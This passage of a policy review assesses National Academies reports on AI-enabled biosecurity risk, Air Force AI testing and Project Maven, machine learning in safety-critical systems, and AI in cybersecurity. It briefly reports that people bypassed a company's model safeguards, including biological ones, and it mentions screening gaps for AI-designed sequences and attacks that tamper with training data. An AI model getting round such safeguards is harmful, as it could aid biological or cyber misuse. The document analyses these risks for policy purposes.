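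Later evidence confirms that warning. Technology Networks' *AI and Synthetic Biology* describes a test in which some screening systems were better than others at detecting proteins of concern. The testers concluded that developers should keep testing their software against new threats and improving it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has said that current tools could miss new AI-designed sequences of concern. The Washington think tank CSIS expects, in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, that screening against fixed lists will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time.

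None of this shows that anyone has made a weapon, and the conclusion that harm from toxins would probably be local still holds. But the report's reassurance about production is now a little weaker, because screening is one of the things that make production hard for people who intend harm.

### What about chatbots?

The committee covered large language models (LLMs) trained or adapted on biological data, but it considered general-purpose LLMs such as ChatGPT and Claude only as possible future assistants that operate biological tools. The statement of task did not clearly require this limit. The task was to examine how AI could increase biosecurity risks, "including" the risks from models trained on biological data, which allowed the committee to consider other kinds of models too.

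In its defence, the committee said that most earlier risk assessments had dealt with chatbots and that there was little evidence about biological tools. It was also sceptical of some of the chatbot research. In one study, students asked chatbots for information relevant to making a pathogen, and the committee objected that their detailed prompts might already have contained the information they were asking for. The objection is fair, but it applies to one study and is no reason to think the risk is small.

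The omission matters because the two kinds of AI could help different people. Biological design tools are most useful to people who already have expertise, while LLMs can explain things to people who lack it. LLMs therefore bear directly on the expertise an attacker needs, which is one of the framework's four factors. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) had separated these risks two years earlier, and judged that models like GPT-4 could provide information that might have helped past weapons programmes succeed.

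The committee's brief comments on LLMs are out of date. It wrote that LLMs could not reason well, though they were improving and might become real partners in scientific work. They now reason far better. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), warning of a real possibility that AI would meaningfully erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. The signatories know their own models well, but their warning is weaker evidence than a measurement of how much AI helps people make such weapons.

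There is also some evidence that people can get around companies' safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed its models' protections, including biological ones. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view, treating general-purpose models, biological data and biological tools as separate problems, each with its own recommendations. The Academies' narrower scope was defensible for a study that had to be quick, but it means the report is not evidence that AI in general adds little biological risk.

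### Uptake

The report lost its original political backing before it came out, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The committee had addressed its if-then recommendation to the AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. CAISI could still do the work under its new name, but CSIS has since urged it to evaluate advanced biological design tools, which suggests that the committee's recommendation had not settled the matter.

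In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration warned that AI could create new ways for malicious actors to make harmful pathogens, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. The committee shared this concern, but the same concern had led to the study, so the warning is poor evidence of the study's influence.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which came a year later, is a closer match. It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways. It mostly exempts purely computational work, including AI design, but applies once a project plans to create or modify a dangerous agent in the real world. The White House science office must also convene a group of agencies to monitor advances in AI and biology.

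The policy's distinction between computation and physical work resembles the committee's thinking, as does its continuous monitoring. But the policy doesn't cite the report, and it lacks both the "if" and the "then" because it doesn't name any dataset or AI capability that would trigger an assessment. On the earlier scale of uptake, it is similar policy at most.

The policy may even conflict with the committee's call for vigorous research on infectious agents. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warned that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The government says the policy does not prohibit developing essential vaccines and treatments.

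The government has gone furthest on DNA screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the stricter policy that the White House adopted in November 2026 to replace a 2024 framework. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NIST will verify the screening systems and test them for weaknesses, and violators can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, does not cover privately funded laboratories.

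This goes beyond what the committee asked for, which was mainly research. It also has other likely causes. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the momentum behind screening to national security concerns in both parties, support from industry, and biosecurity incidents.

A Senate bill similar to the committee's advice on data would direct NIST to set standards that make biological datasets ready for AI. The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 briefing for legislators described that bill, the two new policies and the companies' own safety frameworks, but did not mention the Academies' study.

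## What do the reports say about machine learning in safety-critical systems, defence and cybersecurity?

In December 2018 the National Academies held a workshop for the US intelligence community on attacks against machine learning (ML), funded by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Because ML models learn from examples, an attacker can sometimes make a model fail by tampering with those examples or by slightly altering its input. *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems* (Casola and Ali, 2019) records the discussion but makes no collective recommendations. The same problem came up again in the Academies' later work for the Air Force.

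### Testing AI in the Air Force

The Air Force asked the National Academies whether its Test Center could test AI properly under realistic conditions, how attackers might corrupt AI systems, and what research could help detect such corruption. The resulting consensus study, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (September 2023), found that the Air Force could not yet build AI into its systems successfully, and would not be able to without much better testing. There was little to test at the time, as 74 of the Air Force's 80 AI projects in April 2021 were research and development.

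The Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two separate stages. In developmental testing, engineers check that a system is safe to fly and meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, representative crews check whether it can do its job in conditions as close to combat as possible. If the system fails, it goes back to developmental testing; otherwise the Air Force sends it to operational units, and testing ends once it reaches full capability.

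Testing before deployment works for a bomber because the aircraft that passed the tests is more or less the one that crews will fly for years. An AI model will sooner or later encounter something missing from its training data, such as an unfamiliar vehicle. Developers then have to collect new examples, retrain the model, and test it again in both the old and new conditions, because the retrained model is partly a new product. In *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*, Harper quotes Jon Elliott, a Pentagon testing official, as saying that driving a truck 5,000 miles around a track does not establish the reliability of an autonomous vehicle. Conditions on the track are much the same on every lap.

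The committee slightly overstated the difference. In its summary, it described fielded AI systems that continually change as they learn, but in a later chapter it acknowledged that most current models do not learn by themselves in the field. People retrain them and decide when to install the new version. So the Air Force can control when a model changes, and the difficulty is retesting it fast enough.

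Retraining takes equipment as well as new procedures. Aircraft have to record what their sensors saw in a form that developers can use for training, and the Air Force must plan for this when it orders the aircraft. Commercial retraining systems are usually designed for a fast connection to a distant data centre, which a forward base in wartime may not have. The National Academies committee knew of no commercial product that met these needs, and wanted the Air Force to invest in filling the gaps. May Casterline, the committee's co-chair, told Federal News Network that industry had already solved many of the technical problems. She is a data scientist at Nvidia, which sells the computing hardware that such retraining needs.

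### Project Maven

The study's most persuasive evidence is the history of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find and track objects in drone video. Maven bought computer vision algorithms from commercial vendors and trained them on military data. The vendors supplied their own test results, but Maven's team retested every model on data the vendors had never seen. A vendor that had seen the test data could, even unintentionally, have built a model that did well on the test and badly elsewhere.

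In 2019 or 2020 an updated model did worse in these tests than the version already in use. Every earlier update had been an improvement, so the team wondered whether the tests were flawed. More test data gave the same result. Operators needed the update immediately, but the team held it back. The team then discovered that the vendor had lost several key data scientists, and that their replacements had supplied a version without testing it enough. The model went into use only after further work and retesting.

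The National Academies committee reasonably concluded that the government should not rely on vendors' own tests. But Maven is a single case, and the committee was not detached from it. One member, the retired general Jack Shanahan, had used Maven's lessons to set up a testing directorate at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Maven also had no formal requirements for how well a model should perform. The team and the operators decided together whether a model was good enough.

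### An official in charge of AI testing

The committee thought the Air Force's main problem was organisational. Nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had the authority to change AI testing across the department. An officer at Eglin Air Force Base had been chief of AI test and operations since 2022, but the role was a second job and didn't carry enough power. The committee recommended that the department appoint a general or senior civilian as its "champion" for AI testing, with experience in both AI and testing and the money and authority to make changes.

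As a precedent, the committee cited an earlier Academies study on experimentation in the Air Force, which had also called for a single person in charge. The committee wrote that the Air Force had adopted this recommendation "with great success". General Mark Welsh, then the Air Force's chief of staff, gave the job to General Ellen Pawlikowski, who set up a planning group that was still active in 2023. But Welsh chartered that group and a related council before the study ended. The ongoing study may have prompted him, but the timing makes this weaker evidence that the Air Force adopted the recommendation than the committee implied.

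It is unclear whether the Air Force appointed a champion for AI testing. The Pentagon as a whole has since moved towards the kind of testing that the committee wanted. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testing of AI to keep pace with the model's development and continue after the system enters service. Testers must also have an independent set of data that they do not share with developers, much as Maven did. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a shift from a series of separate tests to a continuum, and urges testers to get involved early in development.

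These policy changes are similar to what the study recommended, and the study may have contributed to them. The Pentagon's operational test office, which issued the manual, knew of the study, since it had posted a description of it in 2022 (DOT&E's *Testing, Evaluating and Assessing AI-Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2022)). But the National Security Commission on AI had called for continuous testing in 2021, and the committee said it was echoing that advice, so the Pentagon could have reached the same policy without the Academies.

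The new rules also have large gaps. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because the procedures for testing them were not mature. The February 2025 guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI to future editions. In April 2025 Shanahan still said that the military would have to overhaul the way it tests technology (Waterman, *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, 2025). That September, the Pentagon conceded in its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) that its measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together were not yet mature. Two years earlier, the Academies' committee had asked the Air Force to prioritize such measures.

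Political support for testing may have weakened too. AI Spectrum India's *Pentagon Moves to Fast-Track AI, Names New Chief Digital Officer* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listing test and evaluation among the barriers to AI that the department was "blowing up". He may have meant faster testing, which the committee also wanted, or less testing.

### Machine learning in safety-critical systems

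*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* examines whether machine learning can meet the standards for systems such as airliners and nuclear reactors. Their designers have much less freedom to accept risk than a military service does in an emergency. The report came out in October 2025 but describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024.

Its committee defined safety as protection from physical harm. This covers a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, but not unfair decisions, breaches of privacy or most of what people now call "AI safety". The committee said those concerns also deserved urgent attention. It did not focus on chatbots, although it acknowledged that they can cause harm.

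Engineers do not regard any system as perfectly safe. They estimate how often each harm will occur and how severe it will be, then try to bring the risk below a level that society will tolerate. That level depends on the use. Traffic lights might need only the lowest of four standard levels of safety integrity, while electronic flight controls need the highest. This approach has helped make commercial jets so safe that, at the 2022 rate of fatal accidents, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before being in one.

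ML fits badly into this tradition because engineers can check an ordinary component against a written specification, but a learned component has only its training examples. The committee also found that ML researchers and safety engineers had different methods and cultures. Researchers mostly tried to improve the average performance of a model in isolation, whereas safety engineers cared about rare events and the behaviour of the whole system.

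The committee wanted researchers to improve four qualities in ML components. A component should estimate its uncertainty about each input, so that it is highly accurate when it reports low uncertainty and other safeguards take over otherwise. Engineers should be able to trace an error to the training data or to operation outside the intended conditions. The component should also detect when an input is beyond its competence. For example, a system that reads X-rays should detect signs of a new disease it has not learned to diagnose. Finally, the component should be robust, meaning that it stays accurate despite a known range of disturbances.

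Detecting when an input is outside a model's competence is probably the hardest of these, and the uncertainty estimates depend on it. A model that fails to detect unfamiliar inputs can give wrong answers with high confidence. The committee admitted that methods for detecting such inputs assume that the training data vary in all the important ways that new situations will, and nobody can check this before the system is in use.

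To address these problems, the committee called for better ways to specify what data a component needs, and for methods to stop models learning accidental associations, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. It also wanted shared benchmarks, explanations that work for large models, and mathematical verification that works on bigger networks. Foundation models could help by, for example, translating ordinary language into formal specifications, but the committee judged that they still fell short of safety standards. Its summary lists ten research gaps without ranking them, which gives little guidance to a funder who can support work on only two or three.

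This agenda is most useful to research funders and the bodies that write safety standards. Both work slowly, so fourteen months is too soon to judge the study's uptake.

### How far is machine learning from the target?

The committee wrote that the best computer vision algorithm classified 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems was an error rate of one in a billion. The algorithm's 3% error rate is 30 million times that baseline.

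The 97.0% figure is misleading. The committee took it from Tan and Le's 2019 paper on EfficientNet, a family of image recognition models. It is the largest model's "top-5" accuracy, which is how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The model's first guess was right only 84.3% of the time. A car has to act on one interpretation of its surroundings, so the first guess is the fairer measure, and using it raises the gap to about 157 million times. The algorithm was also five years old by the end of 2024, and others had overtaken it. The mistake does not weaken the committee's argument, since the corrected gap is larger, but it is an odd one for a peer-reviewed study to make in its main example.

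A bigger problem is that the two rates measure different things. The ImageNet figure is errors per image. Safety targets usually refer to dangerous failures per hour of operation, as in aviation, though the committee did not give a unit in its summary. If a car's camera took ten images a second, a model with a 3% error rate would misclassify about 1,080 of the 36,000 images taken in an hour. Few of those errors would cause a crash, because another image would arrive a tenth of a second later. But errors tend to come in runs, since a model that misses a pedestrian in one image will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. The ratio of 30 million therefore does not measure how unsafe a car would be, but it does support the committee's more modest claim that existing ML methods cannot close the gap alone.

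The usual remedy is redundancy. Suppose a car has six detectors, each of which misses 3% of obstacles, and it brakes if any of them detects something. If their errors are independent, the probability that all six miss the same obstacle is 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion, which just meets the target. With five detectors, the probability is 24 in a billion, which is too high. If each detector had the error rate of EfficientNet's first guess, the car would need twelve.

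The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the detectors fail independently. Fog impairs all six cameras, and six models trained on the same images will tend to fail on the same unusual object. If one obstacle in 1,000 defeats all the detectors at once, the system misses at least one in 1,000, a million times the target, however many detectors the designers add. The committee therefore suggested radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as backups that can work when cameras fail. Different types of sensors share fewer weaknesses but still have some in common, and a car that brakes whenever any detector reports an obstacle will also brake for more false alarms.

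### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity differs from safety engineering because attackers deliberately search for the case that defeats every detector, whereas hazards such as fog do not. The Academies' rapid expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity, published on June 24, 2026, represents the views of its three authors. Bliss and colleagues expected AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, but thought it might help defenders more in the long run.

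Their argument starts from the long-standing imbalance that a defender has to protect every part of a system all the time, while an attacker needs to find only one way in. AI can speed up much of an attacker's work, such as looking for weaknesses and writing deceptive messages, and it reduces the skill and money required. Defenders also have to check alerts, coordinate several teams, and repair software without breaking the services that depend on it, and these jobs are harder to speed up.

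Bliss and colleagues also warned that AI's abilities in this area were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. There was no widely accepted way to assess how well a system attacks or defends, or to track changes over time. They compared the situation to the early internet, when companies neglected security because it was harder to demonstrate than new features. Regulation, reporting rules and insurance gave companies better reasons to care about security, but only after serious breaches.

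Restricting access to the most capable models, or exports of the chips that run them, could buy time. The report says such limits are unlikely to last, because developers around the world release models that anyone can download. While the report was being written, Anthropic initially limited the release of Claude Mythos because of what it could do. Bliss said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that limiting release was not sufficient and that building resilient systems mattered much more.

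The report's case for long-term optimism is that defenders can see their own systems in far more detail than outsiders can. AI could use that knowledge to find weaknesses, repair them and watch for intruders continuously, instead of in occasional reviews. This is plausible, but it depends on organisations paying for the work. A hospital with old equipment and two overworked technicians might face the new attacks long before it gets the new defences. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), report co-author Paul England described the central task as shortening the time between the period of greater risk and the period of stronger defence, but the report's summary did not estimate how long that would be.

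### Later assessments

In a survey of other experts reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% shared the near-term worry, saying AI was helping attackers more than defenders. More than 80% thought it very likely that AI would improve every kind of defence they were asked about. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*.

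The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, released *AI and Cybersecurity* on November 20, 2026. It agrees with the consultation that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks. In one example, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services in February 2026 to exploit stolen passwords. The targeted devices had weak passwords and no second check on the user's identity. This fits the consultation's claim that AI reduces the skill an attacker needs, and its advice that ordinary security has to improve across society. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence, a problem the consultation had raised five months earlier.

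GAO emphasised the dangers of letting AI run the defence more. Its 16 policy options include requiring a person to authorise consequential actions, keeping a predictable fallback for critical functions, and restricting autonomous AI in those functions until someone has certified it. Bliss and colleagues recognised that attackers could manipulate automated defences, but they also warned that autonomous attacks could happen on a scale human defenders couldn't handle. If they are right, defenders who wait for a person to approve each important step could lose the advantage of using AI, though removing that person could be worse if the AI is unreliable. Without agreed measurements, it is hard to know which danger is greater for a particular system.

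There is little sign so far that the consultation changed policy. It made no formal recommendations, so governments could at most use its analysis. Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* describes an order from President Trump for a classified process to benchmark AI's cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early government access to advanced models. The order would address part of the measurement problem, but Trump signed it earlier in June, before the consultation came out. GAO reached its similar conclusions after interviewing its own sources and holding its own meeting of experts, so the agreement is better evidence that the diagnosis is sound than that GAO took it from the Academies.
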